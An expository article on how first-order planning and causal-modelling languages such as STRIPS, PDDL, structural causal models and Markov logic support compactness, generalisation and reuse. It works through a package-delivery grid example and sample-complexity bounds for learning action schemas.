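# Compact first-order languages in AI planning and causal modelling: what they contribute to generalisation and reuse

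## What a first-order description of a world is

In artificial intelligence, planning is the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. A planning program needs a model of which situations can arise in its world, which actions are possible in each, and what each action changes. Causal modelling, used in statistics and the sciences, has the related aim of building a model that can predict what would happen if somebody intervened. Even small worlds can have far more situations than anyone could list, so researchers in both fields write their models in formal languages that keep the description short. Many of these languages are first-order, which means that a rule can use a variable to stand for any object, such as any package or any cell, instead of naming each one.

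A short description saves memory. In *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan* (2021), Hector Geffner argued that compact first-order languages also supply the ingredients for generalisation, transfer and the reuse of knowledge, because people designed them for those purposes. Judging that claim requires some familiarity with the descriptions.

### Delivery, state by state

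Delivery is a toy world from Geffner's paper. An agent moves one cell at a time on a rectangular grid, picking up and dropping packages, and can carry at most one. The goal is usually to bring all the packages to a target cell.

A small world might have three cells in a row, c1, c2 and c3, two packages, p1 and p2, and an agent that moves between neighbouring cells and carries at most one package. The most literal model of this world is a state graph, which has a node for every possible situation and an arrow for every action that leads from one situation to another. When the agent is carrying nothing, the agent and each package can be in any of the three cells, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 situations. When it holds a package, there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 situations, given by the choice of package, the agent's cell and the other package's cell. The graph therefore has 45 nodes and 96 arrows, of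 which 60 are moves, 18 are pick-ups and 18 are drops. *Language-Based Causal Representation Learning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2022) uses this same graph as its example.

A computer can search the graph for a route to a goal, and this is sufficient for 45 nodes. But the nodes have no internal structure, so the graph doesn't show that the agent is in the same place at nodes 12 and 30. Adding a fourth cell or a third package also requires a new graph, and the graphs grow quickly. With n cells and k packages, the graph has n^(k+1) + k·n^k nodes, which is about 293 million for a 5 × 5 grid with five packages.

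### The same world in facts

A propositional description improves on this by breaking each situation into true-or-false facts, one for each thing that can vary, such as agent-at-c1, p1-at-c1, hold-p1, and freehand for an empty hand. Twelve facts are enough for the small world, and a state is a list of the ones that are true.

Actions then become rules about facts. The action pick-p1-c2 requires agent-at-c2, p1-at-c2 and freehand. It makes hold-p1 true, and p1-at-c2 and freehand false. Because p2 does not appear in the rule, the rule covers three arrows of the state graph, one for each cell where p2 could be. Sixteen such rules (four moves, six picks and six drops) generate all 96 arrows.

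Each fact is still a single label, though. A human reader can see that agent-at-c2 and agent-at-c3 have something in common, but in the formalism they are two unrelated symbols. A person or program has to write a separate pick rule for every package in every cell. A 10 × 10 grid with ten packages needs 2,360 rules, nearly all of them copies with the names changed.

### Predicates and action schemas

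A first-order description replaces unstructured labels with predicates applied to objects. A predicate names a property of an object or a relation between several objects. The predicates in Delivery are agent-at(x), for the agent's cell; at(o, x), for package o lying in cell x; hold(o), for the agent holding package o; adj(x, y), for neighbouring cells; and freehand, which takes no object. Filling a predicate's slots with named objects gives a ground atom, such as at(p1, c2). A ground atom plays the same role as a propositional fact, but its predicate and objects are explicit. A state is the set of ground atoms that are true in it. Any atom missing from the set counts as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption.

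An action schema, in turn, has variables where the propositional rule had names. It lists preconditions, the atoms that must be true before the action, and effects, the atoms that the action makes true or false. Delivery needs three schemas:

```
move(x, y)
  Pre: agent-at(x), adj(x, y)
  Eff: agent-at(y), not agent-at(x)

pick(o, x)
  Pre: agent-at(x), at(o, x), freehand
  Eff: hold(o), not at(o, x), not freehand

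drop(o, x)
  Pre: agent-at(x), hold(o)
  Eff: at(o, x), freehand, not hold(o)
```

These schemas match those in the slides of Bonet and Geffner (2026), *Representation learning to act and plan*, except that two predicates have different names and the drop schema includes the effect "not hold(o)", which is missing from the slide. Without that effect, the agent would still count as holding a package after putting it down, so it could walk to the next cell and drop the package again, leaving it in two places.

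The slip has that consequence because, by convention, whatever an action's effects do not mention stays as it was. The move schema contains nothing about packages, so packages stay put when the agent walks. This convention comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program for robot problems. The technical note *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes the program, as does a conference paper also titled *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). In an earlier system that worked purely by proving theorems, each action needed extra axioms for the relations it did not touch, for instance that an object keeps its position when the robot moves. In STRIPS, each action lists only its changes, in an "add list" and a "delete list", though the program still used a theorem prover to check whether an action applied in a given state. Today, STRIPS means the simple language in which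 states are sets of atoms and actions add and delete atoms.

### Domain, instance and grounding

Most planning researchers now write such schemas in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee under Drew McDermott drew up the first version for a planning competition in 1998, so that competing programs could read the same problems. Its manual, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, describes the aim as expressing the "physics" of a domain, meaning which predicates there are, which actions are possible and what they do. Advice on how to reach a goal stays out. In PDDL the pick schema looks like this, with question marks in front of variables:

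```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?o - package ?x - cell)
  :precondition (and (agent-at ?x) (at ?o ?x) (freehand))
  :effect (and (hold ?o) (not (at ?o ?x)) (not (freehand))))
```

A planning problem P has two parts, and researchers write it as P = ⟨D, I⟩. The domain D contains the predicates and the action schemas, and many problems share it. The instance I contains the objects, the initial state and the goal of one problem. For the three-cell world, with the agent starting in c1 and both packages due there, I is:

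```
(define (problem two-packages)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects c1 c2 c3 - cell  p1 p2 - package)
  (:init (agent-at c1) (freehand) (at p1 c2) (at p2 c3)
         (adj c1 c2) (adj c2 c1) (adj c2 c3) (adj c3 c2))
  (:goal (and (at p1 c1) (at p2 c1))))
```

Grounding a schema means replacing its variables with objects from the instance, which gives a specific action. Just after the agent has walked from c1 to c2, the state is {agent-at(c2), at(p1, c2), at(p2, c3), freehand}, leaving out the adjacency atoms, which never change. Substituting p1 for o and c2 for x in the pick schema gives the preconditions agent-at(c2), at(p1, c2) and freehand. All three are in the state, so the ground action pick(p1, c2) applies. It deletes at(p1, c2) and freehand and adds hold(p1), so the new state is {agent-at(c2), hold(p1), at(p2, c3)}. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, a primer on the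 field, write the general rule as s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), where s is the old state, s′ is the new state, and del(a) and add(a) are the atoms that action a deletes and adds.

A plan is a sequence of ground actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. The shortest plan here has ten steps. The agent fetches p1 (move, pick, move, drop) and then p2, which is one cell farther away and takes two moves each way.

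A predicate or schema with k variables has up to n^k groundings over n objects. With the five objects here, each of the three two-variable schemas has 25 groundings, or 75 in total. Many are meaningless, such as picking up cell c1 in package p2. Types such as "cell" and "package" exclude these, and the adjacency atoms exclude moves between cells that do not touch. This leaves sixteen ground actions, the same sixteen as in the propositional description. Many planners begin by grounding everything, while lifted methods keep the variables and work with the schemas directly.

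The table compares the descriptions on three instances. The counts follow from the definitions above, and the ground atoms leave out adjacency.

| Instance | States | Ground atoms | Ground actions | Schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 3 grid, 2 packages | 45 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 × 5 grid, 5 packages | about 293 million | 156 | 330 | 3 |
| 10 × 10 grid, 10 packages | about 1.1 × 10²² | 1,111 | 2,360 | 3 |

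The last column makes the first-order description look slightly more compact than it is, because the instance I does grow with the grid. On the 10 × 10 grid, it has to list 110 objects and 360 adjacency atoms.

PDDL can also express much more than Delivery needs. In the 1998 manual's example, moving a briefcase changes the location of the briefcase and of everything inside it. The schema expresses this with a single effect of the form "for every object z, if z is in the briefcase, z is now at the new location". Later extensions and related languages added numbers, time and chance.

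### Structural causal models

In Delivery, actions have certain results. Medicine and economics rarely offer that, and there the usual formal language for the effects of an action is the structural causal model, or SCM. It has four parts, in the definition given by Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*: a set of observed variables; a set of unobserved ones; for each observed variable, a function that computes it from its direct causes; and a probability distribution over the unobserved variables. Each function is a mechanism. Judea Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates the idea with a chain of three variables:

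```
Z = f(U1)
X = g(Z, U2)
Y = h(X, U3)
```

Let Z be whether a doctor advises a patient to take a drug, X whether the patient takes it, and Y whether the patient recovers. The U terms stand for everything else that affects each variable. Suppose that half of all patients get the advice, that 90% of those patients and 10% of the others take the drug, and that 80% recover with the drug and 20% without it.

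An intervention, which Pearl writes do(X = x), deletes the function for X and puts a fixed value in its place. The other functions stay. For do(X = 1), where 1 means "takes the drug", the model becomes:

```
Z = f(U1)
X = 1
Y = h(X, U3)
```

Every patient now takes the drug, whatever the doctor said. Among these patients, 50% had the advice, compared with 90% of those who take the drug in the original model, because taking the drug no longer depends on the advice. The recovery rate is 80% in both cases, since in this model advice affects recovery only through the drug and the U terms are independent of one another. If advice and recovery had a common cause, the two recovery rates would generally differ. For instance, doctors might recommend the drug mainly to patients with a mild form of the illness, who are likely to recover anyway. The modified model would then give the recovery rate under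 the intervention.

All of this depends on Pearl's explicit assumption that each function is autonomous, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. He dates the basic elements of the structural causal model (SCM) to the mid-1990s and traces them to the geneticist Sewall Wright's path diagrams of the 1920s.

Geffner sees planning languages as closely related to SCMs. Planning languages describe how interventions affect states, while SCMs describe how they affect probability distributions. A basic SCM also differs in form, because it has a fixed list of variables and is in that sense propositional. Ejaz and Bareinboim have since built a version with objects and relations that one can ground for any collection of objects.

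### Rules with probabilities

Ordinary probabilistic models have the same limitation. *Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2015) gives the example of a burglar alarm that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off. A Bayesian network can represent this easily. It is a graph of random variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on its parents. But if there are many houses, the modeller has to add a burglary variable and an alarm variable for each house separately, with the same tables every time.

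A first-order probabilistic model replaces the copies with a rule that has a number attached, and the number applies to every object that fits the rule. ProbLog's *Social networks (Friends & Smokers)*, a worked example for the programming language of that name, contains the line

```
0.4::asthma(X) :- smokes(X).
```

which means that any person X who smokes has asthma with probability 0.4. For four people the line stands for four ground rules, and for a million people it stands for a million. Other lines give each person a 0.3 chance of stress, which leads to smoking, and each person a 0.2 chance of influencing any given other. So a person with exactly one friend, who definitely smokes, escapes smoking only if both causes fail, which has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The chance that this person smokes is 0.44, and the chance of asthma is 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.176.

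The attached number need not be a probability. In a Markov logic network, which Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, introduced, it is a weight on a logical formula. "Smoking causes cancer" has weight 1.5 in their example, and "friends either both smoke or both don't" has weight 1.1. A possible world is one complete assignment of true and false to the ground atoms, and its probability is

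P(world) = (1/C) · exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …)

where wᵢ is the weight of formula i, nᵢ is the number of its groundings that are true in that world, and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A world that breaks a rule is less likely, but it remains possible. Take one person and the cancer rule alone. The world in which this person smokes and has no cancer is e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times less probable than each of the other three, so a smoker has cancer with probability of about 0.82. With two people, Anna and Bob, the predicates for friendship, smoking and cancer produce eight ground atoms and hence 256 possible worlds. Richardson and Domingos call the network a template: a different list of people gives a different ground model, and every grounding of a formula carries the same weight.

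### Compactness, generalisation, transfer and reuse

It is easy to run these words together, because a good domain description often has all four virtues at once.

A description is compact only relative to its language and to the alternative it is compared with. A list of three schemas is short compared with a list of 2,360 ground actions, which is itself short compared with a list of 10²² states. Similarly, by Russell's figures, the rules of chess take one page in first-order logic, about 100,000 pages in propositional logic, and about 10³⁸ pages as a finite automaton, which is in effect a state graph.

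A description generalises if it is right about instances that were not used to write or learn it. A compact description can fail to do this. If there is only ever one package, one can drop its name and write package-at(x) instead of at(o, x). The result is shorter and correct for one package, but it cannot express where a second one is. Bonet and Geffner (2022) ended up with such a description when they looked for the most compact way to describe a 1 × 3 grid with a single package. From the grid with two packages, they obtained a domain that works for any number of packages on a grid of any size.

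Transfer means applying knowledge from one task or population to another. A hospital may want to know whether a recovery rate measured elsewhere holds for its own, older patients. A planner's designer may want to adapt Delivery to model a warehouse robot whose battery runs down. Most of what the designer knows about Delivery still applies, but the move schema has to change because moving now requires and uses charge.

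Reuse is narrower, because the same written piece has to go into several models unchanged. A designer who adds locked boxes to Delivery can keep move, pick and drop as they are and write one more schema for opening a box. The 1998 PDDL manual has a keyword, `:extends`, that lets one domain inherit the types, constants and actions of another. The drug example also involves reuse, since the model after do(X = 1) keeps the original functions for advice and recovery.

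## How one description serves many problem instances

The same three Delivery schemas describe both a three-cell corridor and a hundred-cell floor. Geffner's argument for compact first-order languages depends on this reuse. The steps of the argument need to be considered separately, because some of them would hold even if the others failed.

A flat model such as a state graph soon becomes too big to store. For ten packages on a 10 × 10 grid, the nodes alone would fill about 11 billion terabytes at one byte each, so working with such a world requires a language in which a short text determines a huge model. The short text also helps with computation, because it exposes structure that a program can exploit, for instance to estimate how far a state is from the goal. A bare graph offers nothing similar. Geffner presents storage and computation as the two standard motives for compact languages.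 Both apply even when there is only one problem to solve.

According to Geffner, people who write planning descriptions want to reuse them in similar problems with minor changes. Variables that range over objects are essential to this, because they let the domain carry over to the next problem unchanged. Geffner concludes that a learning program should aim for the same kind of description if its model is to hold beyond the problems it trained on.

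A first-order description can be reused because its rules contain variables and the objects are kept in a separate file. Compactness alone is not enough. A propositional description of the 10 × 10 world has 2,360 rules in place of 10²² states, so it fits in memory, and planners can exploit its structure. But it has no rule for picking up an eleventh package, and adding that package would require 200 new rules.

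### A small change should need a small edit

Six decades earlier, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) had a similar aim. It proposed the advice taker, a program that people would improve by telling it facts in a formal language. Other representations available at the time, such as nerve nets, Turing machines and ordinary computer programs, can represent any behaviour a machine might learn. But McCarthy objected that a small, interesting change in behaviour hardly ever corresponds to a small change in such a representation. He compared it to a genetic code made of blueprints, where a mutation would usually produce a wart, or parts that do not meet. He therefore required that interesting changes have a simple expression, and he thought a machine unlikely to discover an abstraction that it could not represent fairly simply.

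McCarthy returned to the problem of generality in his 1971 Turing Award lecture, which he never published. *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), the essay he eventually wrote in its place, described the problem as "almost as unsolved as ever". Its first symptom was that a small addition to the idea of a program often forced a complete rewrite, beginning with the data structures. McCarthy's remedy was to state facts without regard to how anyone would use them. For example, the fact that colliding objects make a noise can help someone make a noise, avoid one or explain one. It can also help someone infer from a squeal of brakes followed by silence that two cars did not collide.

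*PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) extended the planning language PDDL for the 2002 planning competition and kept McDermott's maxim "physics, not advice". A pick schema, for example, records only what picking up requires and changes. One program can use it to search forwards from the initial state, another to work backwards from the goal, and a third to check someone else's plan. Fox and Long trace the separation of domain descriptions from problem instances to an early design decision in PDDL.

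McCarthy also thought that generality requires more complex reasoning programs, because each gain in expressive power makes reasoning harder to program. In the 1960s he had developed the situation calculus to try to describe the effects of actions independently of any particular problem. In it, s′ = result(e, s) is the situation that follows when event e occurs in situation s. The theorem provers of 1969 were too slow to use it, and STRIPS was the practical alternative. McCarthy found STRIPS much more specialised, and he observed that its users had to choose their facts carefully, or a fact that an action had made false would remain in the state description. For example, the drop schema without "not hold(o)" leaves hold(o) true after the object is dropped.

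### Adding a package, adding a row

Delivery makes it possible to measure how large an edit a change requires. For c cells and k packages, the state count from the previous section is

c^(k+1) + k·c^k = c^k · (c + k)

so the number of packages sits in the exponent. The other counts grow far more slowly. There are c atoms for the agent's position, k·c for the positions of packages, k for holding one, and one for the empty hand, which add up to (c + 1)(k + 1). The ground actions are 2·k·c picks and drops, plus one move for each ordered pair of neighbouring cells.

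The table starts from a 10 × 10 grid with ten packages and applies two changes separately. Each object name, initial atom or goal atom in the instance counts as one "entry".

| | 10 × 10 grid, 10 packages | One more package | One more row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 3 schemas | no change | no change |
| Entries in the instance | 492 | +3 | +48 |
| Ground atoms | 1,111 | +101 | +110 |
| Ground actions | 2,360 | +200 | +238 |
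| States | 1.1 × 10²² | × 101 | × 2.8 |

Adding a package takes three entries, for its name, starting cell and goal. Adding a row takes ten cell names and 38 adjacency atoms, 18 to connect cells within the row and 20 to connect it to the row next to it. There are so many atoms because, as Fox and Long point out, a PDDL instance has to list a symmetric relation in both directions, pair by pair.

A designer could shorten the instance by giving the agent and every package a row and a column, linking successive rows and successive columns with a predicate next(x, y), and writing separate schemas for moving up, down, left and right. Adding a row would then take two entries, its name and its place in the sequence. But the domain would grow from three schemas to six and work only for complete rectangular grids. In the original version, adding a wall between two cells means deleting two adjacency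 atoms from the instance. The coordinate version has no atom for that passage, so a wall requires a new predicate and changes to the move schemas. Moving knowledge from the instance into the domain shortens every instance but reduces the number of worlds the domain fits.

In Fox and Long's example vehicle domain, by contrast, fuel levels are objects (full, half and empty). The instance lists which level comes next, and the drive schema lowers the vehicle's fuel by one level. A finer gauge requires more objects and next atoms in the instance, but no change to the schema. The warehouse robot's battery could be modelled in the same way. The designer would have to rewrite the move schema once so that moving uses charge, and after that a bigger battery would require changes only to the instance.

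### Languages and encodings

Somebody had to choose these predicates, and critics of classical AI object that modelling by hand is too hard to scale. Bonet and Geffner accept this objection to encodings but not to the languages they are written in. STRIPS is a language that fixes what a state, a predicate and an action schema are, whatever the domain. The three Delivery schemas are an encoding in that language. A person can write the encoding, or a program can search for it in data, without changing the language.

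A first-order language makes reuse possible, but how far reuse extends depends on the encoding, above all on its vocabulary. A new instance can add objects but not predicates. When Bonet and Geffner had a program look for the most compact description of a grid with two cells, the result had no adjacency predicate, because the two cells are always adjacent. On a longer row, that domain would let the agent jump from one end to the other. The hand-written Delivery domain has gaps too. It has no predicate for weight, so an instance cannot mark some packages as too heavy to lift.

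If McCarthy is right, nobody can close all such gaps in advance. He wrote that for any axiom, a critic with a little ingenuity can find a wider context in which it fails. The axiom that birds fly fails for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete, and it also assumes there is an atmosphere. An axiom that holds in many contexts tends to be longer than is convenient in any one of them, so a domain's author has to decide which exceptions are likely enough to justify a predicate.

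Dividing a planning problem into a domain file and an instance file guarantees little about what the domain describes. In an extreme case, *The Universal PDDL Domain* (Haslum and Corrêa, 2024) gives a single domain that fits every propositional planning problem. The domain has two types of object, "action" and "proposition", and one schema, apply(a). The instance lists which propositions each action requires, adds and deletes. The schema checks that all the required propositions are true, then makes the added ones true and the deleted ones false. The sequence of actions to which the planner applies the schema is a solution to the original problem.

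Delivery fits too, but its instances become much larger. On the 10 × 10 grid with ten packages, the instance would name 2,360 actions and 1,111 propositions as objects, and it would need 12,080 atoms to list their preconditions and effects. An eleventh package would add 301 objects and 1,100 of these atoms, as well as its starting position and its goal. With the ordinary Delivery domain, adding a package takes three entries.

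The universal domain has fewer schemas than Delivery and covers more problems, but its instances share only the definition of an action, and nothing about grids or packages. Haslum and Corrêa conclude that for some PDDL domains, no special strategy is more efficient than one that works for all domains. They therefore call generalised planning, the search for one strategy that solves every instance of a domain, futile in the general case. Geffner's argument therefore also needs the premise that the domain's author has put real regularities of the world into it. Delivery and the field's standard benchmark domains satisfy that premise, but PDDL doesn't enforce it.

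The universal domain also works only for problems that are already grounded. Haslum and Corrêa prove that no single PDDL domain can express all lifted problems without exponential growth in the instances. In any one domain, predicates have at most some fixed number r of arguments. With m objects there are then at most about m^r atoms and 2^(m^r) states, and a shortest plan cannot have more steps than there are states. But some lifted problems of size roughly n log n have shortest plans of 2^(2^(n−1)) steps. To express one of these, an instance of a universal domain would need at least 2^((n−1)/r) objects, so some of what a good lifted description compresses cannot move into the instance without making it exponentially larger.

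### Which instances belong to a domain

The 1,111 ground atoms of the 10 × 10 world allow 2¹¹¹¹ combinations of true and false, or about 10³³⁴. Only 1.1 × 10²² of these can arise in Delivery. In the others, the agent may be in two cells at once, or a package may be nowhere. The schemas never lead from a proper state to an improper one, but the domain does not prevent an instance from starting in an improper state. *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan* (Geffner and Bonet, 2026) gives similar examples from two standard domains: a package that is both in an aeroplane and at a location, and three blocks where A is on B, B is on C, and C is on A.

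*Formal Representations of Classical Planning Domains* (Grundke, Röger and Helmert, 2024) notes that PDDL domain descriptions "only over-approximate" the domains people have in mind, meaning that they also allow instances nobody intended. This does no harm for a single problem, because whoever writes the instance knows what it should look like. It becomes a serious problem when someone claims that a strategy works "on the whole domain". *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a domain called Spanner, in which a man walks from a shed to a gate, picks up single-use spanners on the way and tightens nuts at the gate. A simple strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. This always works if the locations form a one-way path with all the spanners on it. The program that generated the competition problems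 produces only such paths, but the PDDL domain also permits a map with a side branch, where a man following the strategy could walk past a spanner he needs.

In *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of constraint on problem instances that PDDL cannot express. Legality constraints exclude what makes no sense in the domain, such as a truck in two places, and need to be settled only once. Subset constraints pick out the legal instances of interest for some purpose, such as those in which all the blocks must end up in one tower. Researchers have usually written a separate generator program for each domain, with the constraints implicit in the code, and some papers can define a domain only as the set of instances that a particular generator produces.

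Grundke and colleagues write the constraints down as axioms, rules that derive new atoms from the atoms of the initial state. Their rule for trucks that must be able to reach their destinations can be adapted to Delivery, to require that the agent can reach every package:

```
reach(x) ← agent-at(x), or for some y: reach(y) and adj(y, x)
illegal  ← for some o and x: at(o, x) and not reach(x)
legal    ← not illegal
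```

The first line must refer to itself because reachability involves chains of cells of any length. Ordinary first-order logic has no such recursion, so it cannot express everything that a specification of intended states may need, as Geffner and Bonet also note.

Requiring the cells to form a rectangle takes much more work. Grundke and colleagues assume an arbitrary ordering of the objects. A corner is a cell with exactly two neighbours, and the corner that comes first in the ordering becomes the top left. Of its two neighbours, the earlier one in the ordering starts the top row and the other starts the left column. The axioms then follow straight lines from there to give every cell a row and a column. The map counts as a rectangle only if each combination of row and column belongs to exactly one cell and neighbouring cells have adjacent coordinates. This covers only grids with at least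 two rows and two columns, so the three-cell corridor would need its own rule. With an ordering available, however, axioms of this kind can express every property of an initial state that a program can check in polynomial time.

In PDDL, each problem instance specifies its own goal, so a problem that scatters the packages over ten cells and one that collects them in a single cell both fit the Delivery domain. Grundke and colleagues instead put one goal in the domain, that every package is at its destination, and specify the destinations in the initial state. Axioms can then check, for instance, that all the destinations are the same cell.

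In *Verifinsta*, Grundke, Röger and Helmert (2026) tested competition problems against such specifications and found mistakes in both. Their tool removes all the actions from a problem and uses a planner to check whether "legal" holds in the initial state. They ran it on 1,688 instances from nine domains of the 2023 competition for learning planners. It confirmed 1,560 as legal, rejected 13, and ran out of time or memory on the remaining 115. One rejected instance marked a floor tile as clear although a robot was standing on it. In an earlier run, the tool had also rejected 127 of the 188 instances of Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches for children. Most of these rejections were due to the specification, which required as many portions of bread as sandwiches, while the competition's generator supplied as many as there were children. The researchers changed the specification to match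 the generator.

A formal specification can also be used to generate new instances. Grundke, Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Domain-Independent Instance Generation for Classical Planning*, translate it into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds all the combinations of facts that satisfy the rules. Müller and colleagues object that the computation required can grow exponentially with instance size, and ask a language model to write a Python generator instead. The user supplies the PDDL domain, legality tests in Python, and subset constraints in first-order logic. Over several rounds, the system runs the generator for many instance sizes and returns the errors to the model for correction. It then selects a generator that produces many sound and varied instances. This takes minutes, and the resulting generators are much faster than answer set programming.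 However, a person still has to write the legality tests, and some unsolvable instances pass the solvability check.

A specification defines exactly which instances belong to a domain. Stein and colleagues write the specification as constraints in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies mathematical proofs. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then writes a general strategy as a program, along with a proof that for every instance satisfying the constraints, each action in the program's plan is applicable and the plan reaches the goal. The system produced a strategy and a valid proof for 12 of 13 benchmark domains. Each proof covers only instances that satisfy the constraints, so if the constraints are too narrow, they exclude instances a reader may assume are covered. If the constraints admit an unsolvable instance, no proof can exist.

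### Worlds that STRIPS cannot describe briefly

Some domains are hard to capture in a short lifted description even when everybody agrees on the instances. A STRIPS schema has a fixed number of effects. If the agent could carry any number of packages, and the domain kept an atom at(o, x) up to date for each one, the move schema would need one effect per carried package, so no fixed number would be enough. Delivery avoids this because pick deletes the package's position and drop adds its current one. Full PDDL can also express such changes with a "for every" effect, like the one for the briefcase. In plain STRIPS, the usual substitute is a chain of small steps. Haslum and Corrêa give a STRIPS version of their universal domain in which a single pick takes seven steps: three to check the preconditions, two to delete atoms, one to add an atom and one to finish.

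Quantities cause a different problem. Fox and Long's example is emptying one jug into another, which is possible if the second has enough room. PDDL2.1 has numeric functions, so one schema can compare the amount in the first jug with the remaining capacity of the second and then add the two amounts. In STRIPS, each amount has to be an object, and the instance has to contain an addition table. The table has 5,151 rows for jugs that hold up to 100 whole units, and no finite table is enough for amounts that vary continuously. Even PDDL2.1 does not allow numbers as action arguments, so a pilot cannot choose an arbitrary altitude. Fox and Long excluded numeric arguments partly because many planners ground all the schemas before they start, which requires a finite number of ground actions.

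Bonet and Geffner say that continuous change, change that no action causes, and actions with uncertain results need another language. For example, a door might open and close by itself, or a gripper might drop its package one time in ten. Their learning program searches only for STRIPS descriptions, so it could not recover a compact model of either case, however many state graphs it received.

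## Why a smaller description can be learned from fewer examples

Restricting a learning program to STRIPS descriptions has a drawback, but it also lets the program learn from fewer examples, because it has far fewer descriptions to choose between than a program that considers every possible state graph. This follows from a short counting argument in machine learning theory.

### The counting argument

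Suppose a learner has a finite set H of hypotheses, fixed before it sees any data. It receives m independent examples from one probability distribution and returns a hypothesis that agrees with all of them. A hypothesis is bad if it is wrong about a new example with probability greater than ε, and a bad hypothesis may still agree with all m examples by luck.

1. A particular bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
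2. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
3. That probability is at most δ, a risk the designer chooses, whenever

m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

With ε and δ both at 5%, a thousand hypotheses require 199 examples and a million require 337. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Since there are 2^b different texts of b bits, that logarithm is in effect the length of a hypothesis's description in bits, and each extra bit allowed requires about 14 more examples at ε = 5%.

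In *Occam's razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) showed that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations is also an efficient learner. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, give the derivation above and a version in which the hypothesis may grow with the data, provided it grows more slowly than the number of examples. A learner that just stores its examples in a table fails that condition, and its table is useless beyond the examples it fits. For many classes of problem, an efficient learner can also be turned into one that compresses. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) extends this converse, due to Board and Pitt, to more of the commonly used definitions of learning.

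The bound depends on the size of H, the set of hypotheses the learner could have returned, not on the length of the one it returns. The designer has to choose the language before seeing the data, because anyone can invent a language in which a favourite hypothesis is a single symbol. The argument also assumes that some hypothesis in H fits, so a small H does not help if the language cannot express the truth.

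### Learning preconditions and effects

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, applied this reasoning to action schemas. Their algorithm, Safe Action Model (SAM) learning, starts out knowing the predicates and the name and parameters of each action, but not the preconditions or effects. (Finding the predicates as well is a harder problem, which the next section takes up.) Its data are trajectories, records of successful plans that list every state and every action. A literal is an atom or its negation, and the algorithm works as follows:

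1. For each schema, assume that every literal its parameters can form is a precondition, and that there are no effects.
2. Whenever a literal was false just before a recorded use of the action, delete it from the preconditions.
3. Whenever a literal was false before the action and true after it, add it to the effects.

Their example has a truck, a package and three locations, A, B and C. The schema move(tr, from, to) can form four literals: at(tr, from), at(tr, to) and their negations. Suppose a trajectory shows the truck driving from A to B. Beforehand the truck was at A and not at B, so SAM deletes "not at(tr, from)" and "at(tr, to)". Afterwards the truck is at B and no longer at A, and SAM records both changes:

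```
move(tr, from, to)
  Pre: at(tr, from), not at(tr, to)
  Eff: at(tr, to), not at(tr, from)
```

A single example of a drive is enough to learn a working schema. The learned schema includes the condition "not at(tr, to)", which the true schema lacks, but the extra condition is harmless because a truck is never in two places at once.

SAM's model is safe because SAM starts with too many preconditions. Safe means that whenever the model allows an action, the action is possible and has exactly the predicted result. This holds even when an effect never shows up in the data. Suppose loading switches on a warning light, but the light was already on at every recorded loading. SAM doesn't list the light as an effect, but it keeps "light on" as a precondition, so its prediction is right wherever it allows loading. However, the model may forbid possible actions, so a planner that uses it may find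 no plan for a solvable problem. Juba and colleagues prove that no safe model can allow more given the same evidence.

SAM therefore returns the longest list of preconditions that fits the data, whereas Occam's razor would favour a short one. Its guarantee comes from the small number of lists that were possible before it saw any data. Kearns and Vazirani describe a learner that looks for a short list of conditions. The number of examples it needs grows mainly with the number of conditions that matter, and only logarithmically with the number of candidates. But it requires negative examples, which in planning would be failed attempts, and SAM is meant for settings where such failures must be avoided.

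### Theorem 5 and the truck

For each pair of a predicate and a schema, count the ways to fill the predicate's places with the schema's parameters, respecting types. Let S be the sum of these counts. By Theorem 5 of Juba and colleagues, it is enough to observe

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2S · ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ, SAM then returns a safe model that fails on a new solvable problem with probability at most ε.

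This is the counting bound with |H| = 3^(2S), because each of the S atoms can appear unnegated, negated or not at all in the preconditions, and likewise in the effects. A model is bad if a new trajectory has a probability greater than ε of containing an action that the model forbids. SAM would have deleted the offending precondition if the training data had contained such a trajectory, so a bad model survives only if the data contained none. If the final model is not bad, then for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new problems it allows every step of the plan that the original planner would have produced, so those problems also have a solution in the model.

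In the truck example, at(truck, location) can be filled in two ways for move and one way each for load and unload. The predicate on(package, truck) can be filled in one way each for load and unload, but not for move, which has no package parameter. The total is 6, which allows 3^12 = 531,441 models, and with ε = δ = 5% the bound is 20 × (12 ln 3 + ln 20), or 324 trajectories. Juba and colleagues give this figure, but their load action also has to refer to the package's location. Counting those atoms raises the total to 8 and the bound to 412. The number of trucks, packages and locations does not affect the bound in either case.

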